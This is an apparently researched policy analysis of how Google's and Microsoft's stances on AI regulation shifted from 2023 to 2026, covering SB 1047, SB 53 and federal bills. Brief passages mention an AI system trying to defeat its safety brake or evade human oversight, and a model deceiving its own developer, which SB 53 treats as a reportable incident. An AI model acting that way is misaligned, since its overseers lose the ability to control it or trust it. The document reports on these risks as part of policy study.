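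Preemption then lost support in the House. On 19 November, Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act that would set only a minimum, leaving stricter state laws in place. Campaigners had pressed for this kind of outcome. In May, Tech Oversight (2026) had urged lawmakers to reject any deal that preempted state laws, and had blamed the push for preemption partly on donors to an industry political fund.

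Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the revised bill with two others in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which SB 1047 would not have required. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

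That liability differs from the kind that CalChamber and Meta had fought in 2024. They objected mainly to being liable when criminals misused a model, whereas the SAFE AI Act is about what the model itself does. Even so, a company that hoped a federal law would spare it from developer liability can no longer count on that or on uniform rules. In 2025, Congress considered getting rid of state laws without imposing federal duties, but by December 2026 the leading proposals would impose federal duties and leave stricter state laws in place.

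### A sincere preference or a way to delay

A company may ask for federal law because it believes the federal government should regulate AI, or because it knows Congress is slow and wants to delay any regulation. It would tell a reporter the same thing in either case, so the companies' later choices are better evidence of their motives.

| Date | Measure | Kind of measure | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
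| 2023 and 2024 | White House and Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Joined | Joined |
| June 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Preemption without federal duties | On the probable list of supporters | Not on that list |
| September 2025 | Cruz's framework and the SANDBOX Act | Exemptions from federal rules | Not on the list of supporters | On the list |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary | Signed | Did not sign |
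| November 2026 | Paris Call | Voluntary | Did not sign | Signed |

None of these measures would have placed a binding safety duty on a frontier developer. The moratorium is the most awkward of them for Google. Believing that biological weapons are a federal matter is a reason to want federal rules on them, but the moratorium would have removed state rules without supplying federal ones. Google could answer that Congress was more likely to write a national standard once states could no longer write their own rules. That is possible, but a ten-year ban would also have removed most of the pressure on Congress to write one.

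Microsoft's choices are more mixed. Its support for Cruz's package fits the view that it called for federal rules to delay regulation. Smith's statements in 2026 better fit the view that the preference was sincere, because he defended a federal intervention against another company's model and then named specific protections he wanted. He was by then asking for global rules, which are even harder to obtain than federal ones, so a sceptic could see this as another way to delay. But Microsoft sells in many countries, and conflicting national rules are a real problem for it.

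Even if the companies called for federal rules to delay regulation, some people in each company may have been acting in good faith. Lobbyists and safety researchers often want different things, and a company can publish its researchers' sincere statement while its lobbyists oppose the bills that would put it into practice.

A company could sincerely want one national rule and still oppose the FRONTIER Act's minimum standards, because they leave fifty states free to go further. Its reaction to the July version, which combined federal duties with preemption, would be much better evidence. A company that wanted federal regulation should have supported that bill, or at least proposed changes that kept the duties, while one that wanted delay would have tried to keep the preemption and weaken the rest. Federal lobbying reports would not show which it did, because companies must list the bills they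 lobby on but not their positions on them. The amendments that Google and Microsoft sent to Obernolte, Trahan and the Senate negotiators would be more useful.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Google's response would be a simpler test of its preference for federal rules, because the regulation would be federal and Google has already agreed to its substance. If Google opposed making the accord binding, a preference for federal law could not explain why.

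## How the two companies' language changed from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, a year before SB 1047 reached its first floor vote, Microsoft asked the government to require developers of frontier models to have a licence, a stricter control than the bill would have imposed. In 2025, its president told the Senate how to win a race with China and did not mention licensing models. Microsoft may have changed its mind less than this contrast suggests, because the two texts had different purposes and readers. Google was already writing about a race in 2023.

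### What Microsoft wanted in 2023

*Governing AI* (Smith, 2023) presented Microsoft's plan on 25 May 2023. The week before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to license the most capable models. Microsoft endorsed the idea and called for a new regulator that would license developers to train or deploy these models. To get a licence, a developer would have to notify the regulator before large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, and have both its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. Data centres that tested or ran these models would also need licences.

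Microsoft reasoned that nobody could fully predict what the models would be able to do. It praised American developers' self-imposed standards but did not want society to depend on "good judgment and self-restraint alone". It proposed identifying the models by the computing used to train them, but admitted this measure was imperfect and hoped to replace it soon with one based on capabilities. Microsoft had therefore been willing to start with much the same kind of measure that Governor Newsom objected to in SB 1047.

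"Safety brakes" were a separate and narrower proposal, for AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. The government would decide which systems needed a brake, developers would have to build one in, and operators would have to test it regularly. The data centre would need its own way to intervene if the first brake failed. Microsoft compared safety brakes to the one Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854 by cutting the cable above his own elevator.

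Microsoft acknowledged that a highly capable AI system, unlike an elevator, might try to defeat its brake. In response to this concern, it cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, which had found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude unable to evade human oversight. The results were reassuring about the models of 2023 but offered little evidence about their successors, which is partly why Microsoft also wanted licences and continued testing.

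| | Microsoft's plan, May 2023 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | By computing at first, later by capabilities | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus costly fine-tunes |
| Permission | Licence to train and to deploy | None; the developer decides, and the state can sue |
| Before training | Notice of large training runs | A written and published safety protocol |
| Testing | Inside and outside experts, before release | The developer, before release; yearly outside audits of compliance |
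| Data centres | Licences, with customer checks for sensitive uses | Customer checks and the ability to cut off computing |
| Emergency stop | For AI that controls critical infrastructure | For all copies the developer controls |
| Liability for harm | No proposal | Penalties and damages if the developer broke a duty |

On requiring developers to get permission, the bill was much milder than Microsoft's proposal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in June 2024 that it did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". But the June text included a requirement similar to Microsoft's advance notice, because developers had to write their safety protocol before training and send the state a copy as soon as they had written it.

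SB 1047 went further on liability than Microsoft had proposed. Microsoft wanted the people who design and operate AI to be accountable, with different legal duties for those who build models, run data centres and sell applications. But the company did not say who should pay when a criminal misuses a model.

Most of SB 1047's safety duties should therefore have been acceptable to Microsoft in principle. Its neutrality makes more sense if Microsoft disliked the bill's liability or thought a state was the wrong regulator. The second explanation fits what it told reporters in 2024 and its 2023 plan, in which licensing was meant to support cooperation between countries. A more cynical explanation is that calling for a licence carries little risk while no legislature is about to require one. Large companies can also afford to comply more easily than their smaller rivals. Microsoft tried to answer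 part of that concern by saying that firms other than the big cloud providers should be able to qualify for data-centre licences.

### Google's early language of competition

Google published its proposals six days before Microsoft. *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* opens its section on security by mentioning a "global competition for leadership" and warns of "a new race for technological superiority". It names no rival country there, and adds that democracies have an advantage because they can work together. In a blog post, *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, Google's president of global affairs predicted that economies that embraced AI would end up "outcompeting rivals that are slower on the uptake" (Walker, 2023).

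Google was already making arguments about competitiveness in 2023, before its dispute with California. It used them mainly to argue that governments should pay for research, train workers and admit skilled immigrants. It also said that a halt to AI development would risk "falling behind those who embrace its potential". But it did not treat competition as a reason to avoid regulation altogether. Walker wrote that AI was "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well".

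Google specified some of the rules it would accept. Developers or users of high-risk systems would have to document those systems, have independent experts assess the risks, and disclose the results, with protection for trade secrets. The experts could work for the company itself, so an outside assessment would not be required. Penalties for breaking the rules would be proportionate.

These rules would have depended on what a system was for. Google defined a high-risk system as one intended for an application that could significantly harm people or property, or cut people off from essential services. A general-purpose model with no particular application might not have qualified, however capable it was. So Google's preference in 2024 for regulating people who misuse AI, rather than developers, was consistent with what it had written a year earlier.

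Google wrote little about catastrophe in this paper. It discussed discrimination, disinformation and cyberattacks, and asked governments to fund research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also asked governments to "clarify" how liability for misuse applies to everyone from researchers to end users, but did not say that developers should be exempt.

Google's emphasis had begun to shift by the end of 2023. In *An opportunity agenda for AI*, published on 14 November, Walker (2023) noted that governments were busy with AI governance and wrote that it was "time to widen the aperture" to include AI's benefits. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 twelve weeks later.

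### Who signed the statement on extinction

The strongest language of 2023 came from individuals. On 30 May, five days after Microsoft published its plan, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

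Several signatories held senior posts at Google. They included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim; its co-founder Shane Legg; James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google; and Marian Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI. Microsoft's signatories included its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Scott chaired Microsoft's Responsible AI Council with Brad Smith, so he was close to the company's policy work. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, also signed, but he was head of Inflection AI at the time.

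The signatures show that people near the top of both companies thought extinction was worth preventing. But they are a poor starting point for measuring how the companies' policies changed, because the statement is one sentence long and proposes no law, and most of its signatories at Google and Microsoft were scientists or managers rather than lobbyists. Google's policy paper of the same month did not mention extinction in its discussion of risks. Much of the dramatic difference between the statement and a lobbying document from 2025 comes from comparing different kinds of author.

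Smith's own testimony is a fairer comparison, because he appeared before Senate committees in both 2023 and 2025. In September 2023, Smith (2023) told senators that the countries quickest to adopt a new technology often do better than those that invent it. His example was the printing press, which was invented in Germany. He made the point while arguing for accountability, on the theory that people will use AI more widely if someone manages its risks. On this view, safety rules could help a country compete.

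### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 both companies joined the White House commitments, agreeing to test their models before release, including for biological and cyber risks, and to protect unreleased model weights. Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* later called this "a milestone moment" and reported the company's progress.

The commitments became more detailed while SB 1047 was before the legislature. On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which defined "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm unless the company added protections. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google planned to test its models often enough to notice when they were approaching these levels.

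Four days later, on 21 May, Google and Microsoft were among sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The California Senate passed SB 1047 the same day.

Google wrote its most explicit policy on catastrophic risk in the middle of the dispute over SB 1047. Both the policy and the bill required a written plan, tests for dangerous capabilities and a decision to hold back a model that was too risky. But under its voluntary policy, Google chose its own thresholds and could revise them, and no attorney general could sue if it ignored them. Google evidently thought such dangers were possible, so it must have objected to having such a law at all or to particular parts of the bill.

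### Google's filing of March 2025

On 6 February 2025, the Trump administration asked the public to comment on its planned AI strategy. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the government's page of replies, the strategy's purpose was to find ways to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Google replied on 13 March.

Google complained in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that policymakers had long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It said they had often ignored how "misguided regulation" could harm innovation and national competitiveness, though this was starting to change under the new administration. It also wrote that America led the world, "but our lead is not assured". Although the document was about American leadership, Google named China, the main competitor, only in a passage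 on patents. There it warned that foreign holders of wrongly granted patents could obstruct American companies.

Google still took catastrophic risk seriously. It wanted the government to be able to test frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, where officials have expertise that companies lack. These tests would be voluntary, and a model tested by its home government would not need to repeat them in other countries. Google also proposed that the Commerce Department develop guidelines for security and "responsible scaling", and research safeguards that are hard to remove.

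The clearest change was on liability. In 2023 Google had asked only for clarity, but it now wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", because they often cannot see or control how others use a model. The CalChamber coalition had made much the same objection to SB 1047, and in both cases the reasoning is weaker for a model that the developer runs on its own computers. Google answered that the businesses deploying a model usually understand the risks of a particular use better than the developer does.

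Google also became less willing to accept mandatory disclosure. In 2023 it proposed that the results of risk assessments be disclosed for high-risk systems. In 2025 it recommended the summaries that developers already customarily published, and warned that requiring broader disclosure could show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. The change was a matter of degree, since both papers made an exception for trade secrets.

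### Smith before the Senate in May 2025

The Senate Commerce Committee titled its hearing of 8 May 2025 "Winning the AI Race". In his written testimony for Microsoft, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) adopted the phrase and mentioned China more than a dozen times. He divided the race into three parts: inventing AI, getting Americans to use it, and exporting it. He asked for faster permits for electricity projects, half a million new electricians over ten years, more public research and better training in AI skills.

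Smith's main warning was about Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Western firms had set the early standards in telecommunications, but Chinese subsidies helped Huawei's equipment spread through the developing world. Smith feared that the same would happen with AI. He objected to a Biden-era rule that limited how many advanced chips countries such as India, Poland and Switzerland could buy, because customers there might turn to Chinese suppliers. His concern was lost business abroad, whereas the fear in 2024 had been that companies would leave California.

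He did not mention catastrophic harm, licences for models or safety brakes. He repeated his argument from September 2023 that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it, this time with electricity as the main example. He had used the argument in 2023 to support accountability, but now used it to support training and exports. He discussed trust in only one paragraph, near the end, where he wrote that other countries would use American AI only if they could rely on it.

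The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), gives a fuller picture of Smith's views because it includes his written answers to senators. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether Microsoft supported the AI Safety Institute. Smith said yes, using its new name, and called its work on "rigorous safety standards" crucial. Edward Markey, another Democrat, asked whether AI needed guardrails to prevent harm. Smith agreed that "thoughtful, risk-based guardrails are necessary".

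These answers show that Microsoft had not turned against safety rules in general. Smith also told Cantwell that he would work with her on a binding federal privacy law. But on AI itself he spoke of voluntary, industry-led standards, and he did not return to the idea of licensing frontier models, although both senators had given him the chance.

### The texts side by side

The table applies the same five tests to each text. "Catastrophic harm" means harm on roughly the scale of SB 1047's critical harms, or the weapons that could cause it. For 2024, the table includes Google's letter to California lawmakers, only one clause of which is public, and a statement Microsoft's Robyn Hines gave to KQED.

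| Text | Names catastrophic harm | Asks for binding AI rules | Accepts developer liability | Warns of lost business or leadership | Names China or a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2023 | No | Yes, for high-risk uses | Wants it clarified | Yes: "falling behind" | A "new race"; no rival named |
| Smith, May 2023 | Yes: "large-scale harm" | Yes: licences and brakes | Silent | No | No |
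| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Yes: "extinction" | No | Silent | No | No |
| White House and Seoul commitments, 2023 and 2024 | Yes | No: voluntary | Silent | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | Yes | No: company policy | Silent | No | No |
| Google's letter, 2024 | Not in the public clause | No: opposed the bill | Not in the public clause | Yes, for California | Not in the public clause |
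| Hines for Microsoft, August 2024 | No | Yes: prefers federal law | Silent | No | No |
| Google, March 2025 | Yes: nuclear, biological and similar risks | No: voluntary tests | No, for misuse by others | Yes: "our lead is not assured" | A race; China only on patents |
| Smith, May 2025 | No | No | Silent | Yes: customers could turn to China | Both, repeatedly |

### Whether 2024 was a midpoint

The two companies' 2024 statements do not clearly show a steady shift from fear of catastrophe to fear of China. Google's position on liability comes closest to such a pattern. In 2023 it wanted the law clarified, in 2024 it opposed a bill that would have made developers liable in some cases, and in 2025 it rejected responsibility for other people's misuse. Treating its 2024 opposition as a position on liability is partly a guess, since the public clause of its letter that year does not mention liability.

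Google's other statements show no consistent trend. It wrote about a race in 2023 and 2025, but the one clause of its letter that reporters published does not mention one. It was more explicit about catastrophic risk in May 2024 than in its policy paper a year earlier, and it kept part of that language in 2025.

There is even less evidence about Microsoft. It took no formal position on SB 1047, so its response cannot show what the bill's opponents believed while their views were changing. Hines's brief statement is also too general to show where the company stood between its 2023 plan for licences and the 2025 speech about electricians.

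The view that competitiveness was there from the start fits Google much better than Microsoft, though Google changed how it used the argument. In 2023 Google wrote about global competition and mandatory risk assessments in the same paper and did not treat them as being in conflict. By 2025 it was citing harm to national competitiveness as a drawback of regulation. At Microsoft, Smith had a theory of national advantage in 2023, and the company's plan of that May mentioned American leadership in AI when it asked for public research computing, but Microsoft's case for regulation did not involve China or a race.

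Another possibility is that the companies' views hardly changed and they were telling each audience what it wanted to hear. There is good evidence for this. The government's request in 2025 was about dominance, and the Senate hearing's title referred to a race. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by attacking President Biden's order for treating AI as dangerous, and said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such policies. Smith would have gained little by asking Cruz for a licensing agency. When Democrats later sent Smith written questions about safety, he was more favourable to it.

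Microsoft may also have tailored its 2023 call for licences to its audience, as it may have done with its later testimony about China. It wrote its 2023 plan partly in response to a White House request for safety commitments, at a time when Congress was receptive to regulation. We therefore cannot assume that the texts from one year express the companies' real views while those from the other were written to suit an audience.

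But the change of audience explains only part of the shift. Google could have told the Trump administration that America must lead without also saying that developers should not be held responsible for misuse. Microsoft published a safety framework in February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul, covering weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. This suggests that it was still as concerned about severe risks as before. But its support for licensing weakened, or at least it stopped expressing that support, even to senators who might have welcomed it.

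The third explanation is the November 2024 election. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) described a government moving from caution about risk to "full-throttle acceleration", and Google credited the new administration with a change of direction. Two months after Google's filing, Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) contrasted the mood in Congress with that of 2023, when Altman asked for regulation. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also saw a "notable shift in posture" at the Senate hearing, but gave Altman as the example, not Smith.

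The election's timing fits Microsoft's shift to describing AI as a race, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also released a model in January 2025 that rivalled leading American ones. Dawn's *AI giants give Congress policy wishlist for beating China* (2025) reports that the industry used DeepSeek's success to lobby the new administration. That success would have strengthened the case for worrying about China whoever had won the election. The election also cannot explain why Google was already starting to emphasise opportunity in November 2023, or why it opposed SB 1047 the following summer.

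The best explanation for Google's change is that it already had the competitiveness argument in 2023 and later began to use it against regulation, probably encouraged by the new administration. A change of audience and political climate explains more in Microsoft's case. Both conclusions rest on a handful of documents. A full copy of Google's letter to California could change the conclusion about Google, especially if the letter mentions China.

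The companies' positions in 2026 make it less likely that their concern about AI simply declined. Google signed the White House accord, but the accord was voluntary, so this was close to its 2024 position. Smith moved further by calling for an emergency brake in October, three years after Microsoft had proposed brakes for infrastructure and seventeen months after he had left them out of his testimony on the AI race. Seventeen months is a short time for Microsoft to stop worrying about loss of control and start again, so it is more likely that the worry never went away and that Smith judged the 2025 hearing a bad place to raise it.

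## What happened after the veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed with the bill's author about the danger, but with its opponents about which models to regulate. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. It would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system but left out smaller, specialised models that might turn out to be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security".

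The CalChamber coalition had criticised size as a measure of risk in all four of its letters, and in 2023 Google had proposed defining high-risk systems by their intended application. Newsom also wanted "severe consequences for bad actors", which resembles Google's preference for rules on people who exploit AI. But he did not mention developer liability, open-weight models or China. He praised California's AI industry and worried about curtailing innovation, without predicting that companies would leave.

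Newsom rejected the argument for leaving AI regulation to the federal government, the position closest to Microsoft's stated preference. He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Regulating AI by its use makes sense for software that screens job applicants, because the employer's decision to use it creates the risk. It works less well for the harms in SB 1047. A criminal who wants help with a pathogen can ask the same chatbot that helps students with their homework, even if no company has deployed it in a high-risk setting. Newsom's point about small models is stronger, but it is a reason to regulate more models. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener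 complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed this advice while he could still amend the bill.

### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published their final report on 17 June 2025. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach and did not endorse any bill. It also found that evidence of AI helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had grown since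 the group's draft in March. Some opponents of SB 1047 had called such dangers hypothetical a year earlier.

The group argued for transparency mainly by analogy with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models, so the group wanted them to share that knowledge with policymakers and outside experts.

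Wiener used parts of the report in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the nearly final bill, called it "very light-touch". Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but they decide what standards it contains. Wiener's office stressed that the bill created no new liability for harm caused by AI, though ordinary negligence law still applies.

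| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the full duties | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or of costly fine-tunes | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage by listed routes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
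| Liability for harm | Penalties and damages if the developer broke a duty | No new liability |
| Safety framework | Published; reasonable care required | Published and followed; the company sets its own standards |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; companies describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
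| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computing; 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $150 million in computing, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been fifteen times SB 53's. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to all of that law's requirements. But SB 53's penalties are easier to trigger, because a company can be fined for missing a report or breaking a promise in its own framework, whereas SB 1047's penalties would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat.

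SB 53 was stricter before its final round of amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers dropped outside audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, so the law's protections do not cover outside testers and auditors. The theft of a model's weights now counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. However, SB 53 added one kind of incident that SB 1047 had not named, in which a model deceives its own developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

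Some of SB 53's provisions partly met the companies' preference for federal rules. California's emergency services office can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's. In his signing message, quoted in Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), Newsom wrote that California would need to align its law with any national standard that matched or exceeded it, so that businesses did not face conflicting requirements.

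### What SB 53 suggests about the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it regulated models by size, then signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53's other main threshold, the developer's revenue, is also a measure of size, and neither threshold depends on how people use the model.

The working group had not ruled out computing thresholds, but it wanted them to be easy to update. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the threshold itself. Under SB 53, as the Office of the Governor of California (2025) explained, the Department of Technology only recommends updates each year, and the legislature must pass them. The department can at least propose a better measure than computing, such as a test of what a model can do.

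The group also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its revenue, and emphasised independent evaluation. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had no revenue threshold and required audits, so on these points it was closer to his experts' advice than the bill he signed.

Newsom therefore probably cared less about the size of the models than about what the bill required of their developers. More charitably, he may have been able to accept a crude threshold once the duties were light, because including the wrong model would do little damage. He had also asked for more evidence in his veto message, and by then he had a report from his own experts.

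### Where Google and Microsoft stood on SB 53

At the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 11 September 2025, the vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why "the large platforms" were not taking a position. He replied that he could not speak for them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee approved the bill 12–1.

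The committee's register of supporters and opponents lists neither Google nor Microsoft. This is better evidence of public silence than their absence from the June 2024 register on SB 1047, because the 2025 hearing came only days before the final votes. The Markup's finding that Google publicly took a position on only one state bill that year, about age verification, is further evidence of Google's silence. That silence was a change from 2024, when Google criticised SB 1047 under its own name. Microsoft had taken no position on SB 1047, so its silence in 2025 does not indicate a change.

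Google still did not support state regulation. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) listed it with Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that had warned against state AI legislation. Google had also apparently supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that June. Other large developers were also quiet about SB 53. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill. Anthropic supported it.

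The trade associations were less willing to let SB 53 pass. CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA had opposed SB 1047, and they now opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. At the hearing, CalChamber's Ronak Daylami, who had signed the 2024 letters, thanked Wiener for his work. Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed SB 53 outright, as did a "Business Software Association", presumably BSA, to which Microsoft belonged. In June 2024 BSA had opposed SB 1047 unless it was amended, so it seems to have taken a harder line on a much weaker bill. But the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

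The register lists nine opponents of SB 53, counting both kinds. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to SB 1047. The counts may cover different stages of the process, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the campaign against SB 53 was much smaller.

CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA still had many complaints about SB 53. They wanted it to state clearly that a developer's duties did not extend to models that unaffiliated people had substantially modified. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also thought existing law protected whistleblowers well enough.

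The associations' first complaint was that SB 53 left out small companies that could build dangerous models, such as DeepSeek. They described this as "consistent with our position in SB 1047", but their 2024 letters had complained about small models. SB 1047 would have covered a small company that spent enough on training a model, so the complaint fits SB 53 better than it fitted SB 1047. The working group had made a similar point. The associations also conceded that there were "very real risks" from such models, the same words they had used in March 2024.

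### How much liability explains

Google's public opposition disappeared once Wiener removed liability, but the industry associations continued to oppose SB 53, whose central duty was to publish and follow a safety plan. According to Anthropic's letter of support, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had approaches similar to the ones the bill required. The associations therefore objected to fines, deadlines and state supervision as well as to being responsible for other people's misuse.

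SB 53 left out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and checks on cloud customers as well as its liability provisions, so Google's silence does not show that liability had been its main concern. The cloud checks alone would have affected a large part of Google's business. Anthropic welcomed the removal of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". In 2024 it had asked for fewer advance rules and more liability after a catastrophe.

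The politics had also changed. Newsom had convened the working group, and Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the last amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. A company that expected Newsom to sign the bill had little to gain by attacking it publicly. Google may also simply have gotten most of what it wanted; KQED titled its story *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

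New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The tech industry lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it using California's law as a base. The agreed version removes the deployment ban and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an enforcement office. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

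OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the New York law. Google's and Microsoft's positions are unclear, so the lobbying is evidence about their industry but cannot safely be attributed to either company. Politicians in both states settled on the same compromise, requiring large developers to disclose their safety plans but giving up the power to punish them for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

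### The auditing laws of 2026

California returned to audits a year later, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors will have to register before checking whether a company's controls comply with state law.

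Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. If SB 1047 had become law, its mandatory audits would by then have been in force for about eight months. Illinois has since gone further than California. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), a law signed there in July requires major frontier developers to have independent audits every year.

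An early version of SB 813 would have given companies legal protection if private bodies designated by the Attorney General certified their AI models. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this protection as civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. The official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe a weaker protection, a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person could still have won by proving otherwise. Lawmakers later removed the presumption, along with a proposed state commission on AI standards.

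The Business Software Alliance (BSA) still opposed the bill in its letter of 25 August, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), even though amendments the day before had made clear that audits were voluntary. BSA argued that California should decide which uses of AI needed audits before setting up a system for designating auditors. It also wanted the state to rely on international standards and thought the bill set too few minimum qualifications for auditors.

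BSA's most specific worry was about lawsuits, because the bill made it relevant in court that a company had undergone an audit to a recognised standard. BSA feared that companies would feel forced to buy audits to defend themselves, and asked lawmakers to specify that skipping one could not by itself establish negligence. The concern is reasonable, since evidence that helps an audited company may make an unaudited one look careless, but the bill did not require audits or create a new penalty for skipping them.

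BSA called the system "premature", the word the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had used about SB 1047 two years earlier. A state cannot sensibly require audits until competent auditors exist, but few people will train for the work until someone requires it. SB 813 is one way to solve this problem. BSA proposed using recognised international accreditation instead, which would make companies' obligations more consistent but require California to wait for other bodies to agree.

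Microsoft and OpenAI were members of BSA when it sent the letter, and Google was not. OpenAI announced its support for both bills on the day Newsom signed them, so BSA's letter does not establish what Microsoft thought. There is no clear public evidence that Google or Microsoft took its own position on either bill.

Anthropic's position had changed much more. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Dario Amodei argued in June 2026 that frontier models should undergo compulsory testing and auditing, as aeroplanes do, and that the authorities should block or reverse the release of models that failed. In 2024 he had worried about giving California the power to act before any harm occurred, but he now wanted regulators to have more of that power than SB 1047 would have given them.

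### Whether developers left California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. No clear case has emerged of a frontier developer leaving California or withholding a model from Californians because of the law. StateScoop reported in September that California's agencies had gained access to Anthropic's Claude tools, so at least one developer covered by the law was still supplying its models there. The two best-documented restrictions on model releases that year, on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, came from federal officials.

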